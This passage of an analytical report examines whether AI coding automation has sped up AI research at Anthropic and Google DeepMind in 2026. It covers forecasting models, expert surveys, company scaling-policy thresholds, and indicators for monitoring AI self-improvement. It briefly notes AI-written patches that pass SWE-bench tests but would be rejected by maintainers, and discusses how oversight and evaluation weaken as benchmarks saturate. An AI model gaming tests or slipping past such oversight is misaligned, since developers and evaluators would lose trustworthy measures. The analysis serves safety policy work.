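One possible reason is that Google's models were behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 on its intelligence index, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30, and its best recent Flash model scored 12 points below Argon. If Google's researchers worked with agents about as good as the models it released, they had less help than Anthropic's researchers for most of 2026. Better agents would also take time to raise the scores, because researchers first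 have to use them to build the next model.

Coding may also have been less of a constraint at Google to begin with. Sholto Douglas thought in 2024 that the Gemini programme was short of compute and research taste, not engineers. Automated coding should help such a company less than a smaller one whose teams are waiting for engineers. DeepMind's explanation for Argon, more compute and more organisational investment, fits Douglas's account fairly well.

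The companies' results also differ in what was measured and who judged it. METR's estimate uses unreleased models and Anthropic's own index, while DeepMind assessed itself with a different index. Each company had some interest in its result. Finding no acceleration makes it easier to argue that a new model is safe to release, while finding a large acceleration supports the case for the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive wants. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

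The real difference may also be small. METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 at Anthropic, which would be difficult to see. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15.5 points a year, so a pace 1.3 times as fast would add only 4.7 points over a full year. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is 6.9 points wide, so the uncertainty about one model is larger than the extra gain from a year of faster progress. Many models together give a more precise trend, but a company with few releases could easily describe a modest acceleration as a steady rate.

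The evidence from these two companies is enough to reject the strongest form of the prediction, at least for Anthropic, where a completely unchanged pace fits the scores poorly. But it doesn't show that automated coding speeds up progress wherever a company adopts it.

### What an index of well-specified tasks can miss

An index such as AECI needs benchmark tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers to produce reliable scores. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence involves such tasks, so it's unclear how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

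Benchmarks leave out much of AI research. They can test whether a model can add sparse attention to a codebase and make it run, but it is much harder to test whether the model would have known that sparse attention was worth a month of the team's chips, or why the result was slightly worse than expected. Models' scores could start rising twice as fast while their judgement on such questions kept improving at the old rate.

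Automated coding may even favour the abilities that the index measures. Agents can write large numbers of the simulated tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning. One participant in the 2025 workshop had made about a thousand with AI. Easier coding would give models more practice on checkable problems, so they would improve faster on benchmarks made of similar problems. That progress would be real and valuable to customers, but benchmark scores could overstate how quickly models are getting better at the parts of research that are hard to check.

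Gaining points on the index twice as fast means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, and nobody has a natural unit of capability to check this against. If new benchmarks spread the best models further apart than the old ones did, the index will appear to accelerate even if research continues at the same pace.

Old benchmarks can cause the opposite error, because their scores could fail to show an acceleration just as it became important. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly everything in them. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its mistakes, but its score is barely different from its predecessor's. The estimate of the pace then depends more and more on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

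METR seems to have known most of this, which is presumably why it limited its claim to well-specified tasks and looked at so much other evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still found it plausible that by July Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

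## What forecasting groups assume and predict

Forecasters who predict when AI will take over AI research have to estimate disputed quantities, such as how much experiment compute limits research once code takes little effort to produce, and how quickly AI gains research taste. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its estimates in unusual detail and often revises them. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding several years later than the scenario had, largely because it made different assumptions about what limits research. In November 2026 the group's forecasts returned to 2027, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

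### A scenario driven by labour

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a series of models. A forum discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, discusses some of its assumptions. One model, Agent-1, makes AI research 1.5 times as fast. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. The scenario therefore treats coding and research taste as separate skills, with taste lagging behind.

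The evidence for the speed-ups in AI 2027 was fairly thin. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one of the scenario's co-authors says the team asked people how much faster research would go, and they mostly said somewhat faster. The team reached superintelligence in about a year by letting many small gains compound, so the date depended heavily on nothing interrupting that process. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as about an 80th-percentile case for speed. By publication, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and others on the team had later medians.

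The dates came from a model that forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that would do as much as a company could if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. In the model, software progress depended only on labour, not on compute for experiments. The model also implied that improvements never get harder to find, so doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of progress.

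With median settings, one version of the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder. The replacement gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
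| New estimates for other parameters, mostly about how fast task lengths grow | 1 year |

The first row includes both the correction for improvements getting harder to find and lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. About half of the reduction in those estimates came from fixing a bug. So roughly three of the five years came from modelling how research responds to automation and compute, and only about one came from changed views of how fast AI is learning to code.

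### From code to better models

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 measures AI capability in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model treats different coding tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Tasks that AI can't do therefore limit total coding labour, even if AI does the others almost instantly.

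Coding labour and experiment compute, *C*, then combine into experiment throughput, *X*, which is roughly how much useful experimentation the company gets done:

*X* = [α × (*C*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponent of 0.5 means that a company needs four times the coding labour to get the benefit of coders who work twice as fast. The exponent of 0.65 means that compute has diminishing returns too. The value of ρ gives an elasticity of substitution of 1 / (1 + 0.155), or about 0.87, so code and compute are mild complements. Greenblatt's rule, which has an elasticity of 1, gives similar answers for small changes. But any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra coding can achieve while compute stays fixed.

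Research taste, *T*, multiplies throughput. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone better than 99.9% of researchers has 3.7, meaning that each experiment this person chooses teaches 3.7 times as much. Software efficiency, *S*, then grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *T* × *X*

where β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If a company doubles its research effort once, the growth rate of *S* also doubles, but it then falls back as *S* rises. To sustain the faster pace, research effort has to keep growing. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the cycle begins again.

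Only some of these values rest on data. The forecasters based the throughput values on estimates of how a human research team would do with, for example, a tenth of the compute or unlimited coding labour. Forethought put the same kind of thought experiment to its interviewees.

### How much full coding automation would add by itself

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. A leading company that had one would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the median case, a company reaches this milestone when AI has multiplied its coding labour by 32.

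How much that helps depends on α, which sets the ceiling. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 20, which corresponds to an α of about 0.63. If compute and taste don't change, and both inputs start at 1, then

*X* = [0.63 + 0.37 × (32^0.5)^−0.155]^(−1/0.155) ≈ 1.8

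So coding labour rises 32-fold and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Using Redwood Research's split between algorithms and training compute, overall AI progress would go about 1.5 times as fast. The ceiling matters less at this point than its enormous range suggests:

| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | Speed with 32 times the coding labour |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× |
| 20× | 1.8× |
| 201× | 2.5× |

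Taste has a larger effect. At the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The model represents this as a company in which everyone has the taste of the top researcher. Given its assumed spread of ability, the top researcher's taste is 3.7 and the average at an ordinary company is about 1.1, so research effort would rise about 3.4 times. Together with automated coding, this would make research about six times as fast.

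The size of this gain depends partly on where taste appears in the equation. Extra code has to run on a fixed supply of chips, which limits its benefit, while better taste makes every experiment more valuable and has no such limit at human levels. TasteVal partly supports this, but Claude Opus 5.5 saved chip time there more than it improved final results, so better taste may help a company less in finding something new than in reaching a known result sooner.

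The forecasters also asked whether better research taste could sustain an accelerating loop without further gains in coding or compute. That requires taste to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed in the median case takes 20% longer than the last, so the loop slows down. It speeds up in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence within several years because companies keep adding chips.

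### A new way to date the Automated Coder

The December model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept to the faster trend of recent years, and Kokotajlo now thought that task lengths were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

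That last change exposed a weakness in the method. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length does. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to coding uplift. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over having no AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

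log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. With the same growth rate, a present uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in March, would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's raw estimates from its second trial, would push it back to spring 2029.

The growth rate is harder to defend. Kokotajlo read Anthropic's surveys as showing a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview's position above the long-term trend lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. But part of the measured growth could come from differences between the surveys.

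The full forecasts also use METR's task lengths and AI companies' revenue. All assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

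Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. This is weak confirmation, since the same person guessed the parameters for each method. In a separate check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared events with the original scenario and found that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

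The forecasters adjusted the results for limits that the model leaves out. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would make the dates a bit later. Because Halstead worried about unknown steps that can't run in parallel, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in a quarter of Halstead's simulations. The model also began to include the time it takes to train a new system before an improvement can take effect. Early results from P-Zero's tests, however, led Lifland to expect research taste to improve faster.

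### The acceleration that the model nearly ruled out

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted this as AI having sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, presumably by applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of at least that large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. The new estimate was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

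All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, but the group also tried several ways of extending recent trends:

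| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

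Most of the methods behind these dates depend on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. If the company's staff overestimate their uplift, or its models have merely caught up on benchmarks, several of the dates would shift together. The February date also depends on when the acceleration began. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date, because the simulations that met this condition were accelerating more slowly.

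The authors looked at both the model's parameters and its structure to explain the August error. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding just before the Automated Coder arrives.

The throughput equation shows why this was hard to predict. For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast while training compute stays on trend, algorithms have to improve about 2.05 times as fast. With α at 0.63 and taste unchanged, that takes about 74 times the normal coding labour, more than twice what the model predicts at the Automated Coder milestone. It seems very unlikely that Anthropic had passed it without anyone noticing, so something other than coding labour very likely made up the difference.

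Research taste is one possibility. In the simulations that reach 1.7, AI usually already has about the taste of a median researcher. This partly explains the early date of February 2027, because such an AI needs less improvement. Compute may also limit research less than the forecasters thought. If unlimited coding could make research 201 times as fast, the top of their range, 15 times the coding labour would be enough. Extra experiment compute would also close the gap, as Tadepalli argues.

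If AI taste caused the acceleration, it should continue as taste improves, but if Anthropic mostly gave its researchers more chips, the company has to keep finding chips to sustain it. Simulations that match only the total speed-up can't distinguish well between these explanations, so the November dates are less certain than the forecasters' agreement suggests. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks that many of them are belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months.

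### Experts and superforecasters in 2025

The AI Futures Project's forecasters work together and share a model. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute sought a wider range of views in a pilot survey published in August 2025. It included eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" who had done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions on other subjects.

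METR's main question to experts and superforecasters was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. This meant effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that progress in methods applied after a model's main training was most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical computing power probably wouldn't.

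METR then asked how these answers would change if AI passed various tests. Participants would have learned little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027, and one pointed out that the benchmark seemed to miss novelty and open-ended planning. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This would close most of the gap between the two groups, although the experts' median would hardly change.

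The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Participants thus seem to have wanted evidence that AI could do a researcher's whole job before expecting much faster progress, and they would have learned little from another coding score.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates, but they did not converge. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence,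 and expected that to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent most of the effects.

The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also warns that its eight experts don't represent the field. The record since then slightly favours the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. But this comparison covers what AI can do, so it is little evidence about the superforecasters' doubts that faster AI would quickly transform the physical world.

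### The case for slower change

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that rapid change is possible but gives it much lower odds than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked both how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

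The main disagreement is about what AI could achieve with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In a "software-only singularity", each better AI uses those resources efficiently enough to soon produce a still better one, and the loop continues until software is many orders of magnitude more efficient. A company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long-lasting loop is too weak to give it more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Erdil still expects AI to improve, and predicts that in 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

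Erdil's figure is fairly close to what the December model implies. If full automation of AI research within three years had a 50% chance, and 38% of those cases led to an accelerating loop driven by taste, the combined chance would be 19%. Kokotajlo's higher figure requires either earlier automation or a stronger loop, and Kokotajlo expects both. In the debate, Kokotajlo replied that fully automated research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data, would then "melt away relatively quickly".

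Compute could also slow progress because companies can't expand it at will. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes research on both hardware and software, and makes rapid growth in chips and other capital costly. With median settings, it predicts human-level general AI in 2034. Lifland replies to arguments from scarce compute that AI could also help design and produce chips, and that a company with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. The second reply only works if enough valuable research of that kind exists, and Barnett's history of past discoveries suggests that there is some.

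Other critics think the November update overestimated how much AI already helps. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers a researcher uplift of 7, which would produce a speed-up of about 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. Under Greenblatt's rule, this uplift is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its AI. Tadepalli finds this unbelievable. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep AI, which implies an uplift of about 1.3 by the same method.

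But OpenAI's question compared its frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. GPT-5.2 was already useful for coding, so the full uplift must be higher than 1.3. Tadepalli's comparison is still a good test of the larger claims, because people may accept "seven times as fast" more easily than they would accept losing nearly all their colleagues.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly compares task lengths. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's benchmark trend are 33 times those Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's. The original *AI 2027* figures are more than 100 times either company's. This is a serious problem for any forecast that bases the date of automated research directly on benchmark task lengths, but less of a problem for the later AI Futures forecasts,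 which from August gave most weight to uplift. Companies also get work done with AI that often fails, as long as someone notices the failures.

Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not soon lead to AI that is better than experts in other fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only AI research, while people who expect slow change often think that surpassing experts in other fields depends on data from outside AI research. An AI can't learn how a hospital or a law firm works by running training experiments in a data centre, even thousands of them.

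Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that machine-learning researchers already do most of the work that improves training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. An AI that is good at machine-learning research could presumably do both without expertise in other fields.

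Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, thinks this leaves out the difficult part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. Improvements in learning also often spread to other tasks. The Transformer, for example, was invented for translation and turned out to work for almost everything. But the spread has been uneven, and Patel grants that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems and still can't replace a video editor.

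## Coding automation as a warning sign of AI self-improvement

A company that promises stronger safeguards once AI speeds up AI development has to decide in advance what will count as evidence of that speedup. This is harder than forecasting, because forecasters can revise their dates whenever new evidence arrives. In 2024, coding results were the obvious choice of evidence.

### What company policies count as a warning

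OpenAI previously used SWE-bench to help judge how autonomous its models were. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to dangerous capabilities, has a category for AI self-improvement instead. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a leading indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, or a lagging indicator, the development of new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

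The two levels are far apart. If the assistant is worth one extra researcher, research labour at most doubles. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, and Redwood Research's split between algorithms and training compute, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Making progress five times as fast would require multiplying research labour by about 34. The lower level mostly concerns engineering, and a company could reach it without its models improving much faster.

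In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. One was the ability to automate entry-level research fully, and the other was the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a single threshold, which the company can meet in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

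- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

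Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as the current one on 2 December.

The policy illustrates the doubling with an example. If training compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so twice the rate means an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one. Under Greenblatt's rule, that takes a researcher uplift of about 7.4, or 5.3 with Redwood's split, which gives algorithms a larger share of progress. Anthropic accordingly warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

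Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, attempt ambitious security research, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong case that even a leading state couldn't do catastrophic harm by stealing the developer's models, but says it can't commit to that standard unilaterally.

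### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR reviewed the section on automated research, with access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might well have already crossed the early-warning threshold.

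These judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, while the risk depends on what current models can do and how well the company guards them. An early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

METR published the review on 5 November 2026, with its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The next day Cotra compared that estimate with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. The threshold is easier to cross than "dramatic acceleration" suggests, because an expected doubling is enough and automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. Tadepalli attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra experiment compute, which would probably still meet the threshold. It is unclear from the policy how to count chips that a company adds because AI has made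 its researchers so productive.

Anthropic had told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. The company gave its general pace of improvement and the abilities it expected later models to have as its reasons, not anything it had seen its current models do. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the direction of the research.

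The remaining disagreement is mostly about when the threshold was crossed. If the July models had already crossed it, Anthropic's announcement came nearly four months late. At twice the old pace, those months would contain almost eight months of ordinary progress. The public case for the doubling relies on capability scores over time and hardly uses data on how much code Claude writes.

### From automated code to faster progress

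Someone who treats coding as the main warning sign has to believe something like this:

1. AI that does well on coding tests can do a company's real coding.
2. Automated coding makes researchers much more productive.
3. More productive researchers find better algorithms much faster, even with the chips they already have.
4. Better algorithms make the models improve much faster overall.
5. Better models speed up research again, by more than enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find.

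Only the first two are about code.

Coding tests have been a poor guide to real coding. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, even though the patches passed its tests. This hardly matters inside the companies any more. Anthropic can see that Claude writes most of the code the company merges, so it no longer has to infer this from a benchmark.

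The effect on researchers' productivity depends on how much of their work was coding and how much the additional code is worth. Given an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, researchers were plausibly 1.5 to 3 times as productive. A reply to Kwa's argument describes a team that can test more product ideas than before, and about the same share of them are good. The team therefore finds more good ideas when its tests consist mostly of code. Most tests in AI research also require chips, so faster coding may not increase the number of tests as much.

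The argument is therefore weakest where it assumes that researchers can go much faster on the chips they have. The table shows how weak it is there by giving how much coding alone would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. If training compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 times as fast. The table combines that figure with Greenblatt's rule, for the range of labour exponents that Redwood considers plausible, and with Kwa's simplest model of coding. It assumes that experiment compute also stays on its old trend.

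| Exponent on labour | Researcher uplift needed | Coding uplift needed if coding was half the work | Coding uplift needed if coding was a third of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21× | 450× | 9,500× |
| 0.55 | 5.3× | 28× | 150× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 14× | 51× |

If labour and compute are complements, the required coding uplifts are even higher, and past some point no coding uplift is enough. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code is smaller than every uplift in the table, yet the company's overall pace has apparently about doubled. Coding has probably sped up further since the spring, but it is unlikely to explain the whole doubling. AI must also have helped with other parts of the work, or researchers must have got many more chips for experiments, or both. A threshold based only on coding uplift, set at the level this arithmetic requires, might not have been reached yet.

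The least certain step is whether the acceleration then compounds. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's policy builds a mild version of the same assumption into its threshold, which includes whether the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The share of code that AI writes barely helps answer that question, because the share can't rise above 100% and the answer depends on what happens afterwards.

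### False alarms and missed alarms

A coding indicator gives a false alarm if AI takes over coding while a shortage of compute holds back progress. This appeared to be happening at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when AI wrote most of Google's production code but DeepMind found no significant acceleration.

If labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and Greenblatt's exponents serve as the weights, AI that makes staff ten times as productive doubles the pace of research. Making staff a hundred times as productive raises the pace to only 2.2 times its original level. The coding figures could therefore rise tenfold between those two points while the pace of research barely changed.

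An apparent false alarm of this kind may only be early, however. In the same model, doubling experiment compute makes research 1.29 times as fast at a company without AI, but 1.8 times as fast at one where AI has already made staff ten times as productive. Automated coding can thus have little effect for a year and then a large one when a new data centre opens.

The opposite error is a missed alarm, in which progress speeds up through better experiments, monitoring or analysis while the coding scores stand still. Suppose AI picks experiments so well that each chip does the work of 2.3, roughly the multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on small tasks. Suppose agents that watch the training runs also recover a fifth of the chip time that would otherwise go to waste, so that the same chips do 1.25 times as much. Finally, let faster analysis give a researcher uplift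 of 1.5. Under Greenblatt's rule, research speeds up by a factor of

2.3^0.45 × 1.25^0.45 × 1.5^0.55 ≈ 2

with no improvement in coding at all. The inputs are made up, apart from the multiplier, and that may not carry over to large experiments. But each is modest compared with what has already happened to code.

Coding scores have been nearly flat because models have run out of harder problems to solve. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its ability. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. If the next model made much better choices on that research task, scores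 on the software tasks would reflect almost none of the improvement.

### The case for watching code anyway

Coding automation is easy to measure because a company has a complete record of who merged what and can repeat the same test on every new model. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In another internal test, where models have to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

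That second result also matters for compute, because a program that trains a model 52 times as fast saves 98% of the chip time. Real training code has much less room for improvement, since engineers have already spent years on it. Still, a test like this tracks one of the main ways coding could relieve a compute shortage.

Coding was also the first large part of the job that AI took over, as most researchers had predicted in interviews. It is less clear that this gave an early signal. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from about October 2025, and much of the rise in Claude's coding ability came in the months after that, so the coding figures seem to have moved with the pace of progress rather than ahead of it. They were available sooner, though, because METR did not publish a reasonably confident estimate of the pace until November 2026.

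Easing the coding bottleneck can also matter when coding isn't the only limit on research. Under Greenblatt's rule, even a researcher uplift of 2 makes research about 1.5 times as fast, which few people would call a false alarm.

Logging development work and arranging outside reviews burden a company much less than a pause would, so a company that does them a year early loses little. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger weaker versions of the same precautions. Coding automation would work well as such a threshold.

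### Why it makes a poor main indicator

Once a company passes an early threshold, it has nothing left to watch. Anthropic's clearest evaluations have reached their ceiling and no longer register improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

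Once a coding benchmark stops being informative, outside evaluators have to change their methods and depend much more on the company they are assessing. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with what it knew of earlier models and trends. It ran only a few tests of its own, among them an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off.

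Epoch AI calls the mistake of relying on easily tested tasks "streetlighting", after the habit of looking for lost keys where the light is good. Training a small copy of GPT-2 is easy to turn into a test, but researchers' work is closer to running five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear standard of success, which is harder to test.

If a threshold is crossed while nothing alarming seems to be happening, there is also pressure to rewrite it. Anthropic has already changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the people making them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already provide significant help but don't meet the new standard. The change may be justified, since experience can show that a threshold was in the wrong place, but outsiders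 can't easily tell whether it was made for that reason or for convenience.

### Other things to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far companies have automated their research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. It recommends using several together, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The table includes five of them: coding tests and share of code (one version of the paper's AI research evaluations), task-by-task automation, experiments per unit of compute, and the pace of capability gains.

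| Indicator | What it would detect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tests and share of code | Early automation of the building phase | Reaches its ceiling early, and ignores compute and judgement |
| How researchers spend their time | Work moving from coding to planning, checking or waiting | People may fill the time they save with low-value work |
| Division of compute | Chips moving to AI agents or experiments | Companies can label the same work in different ways |
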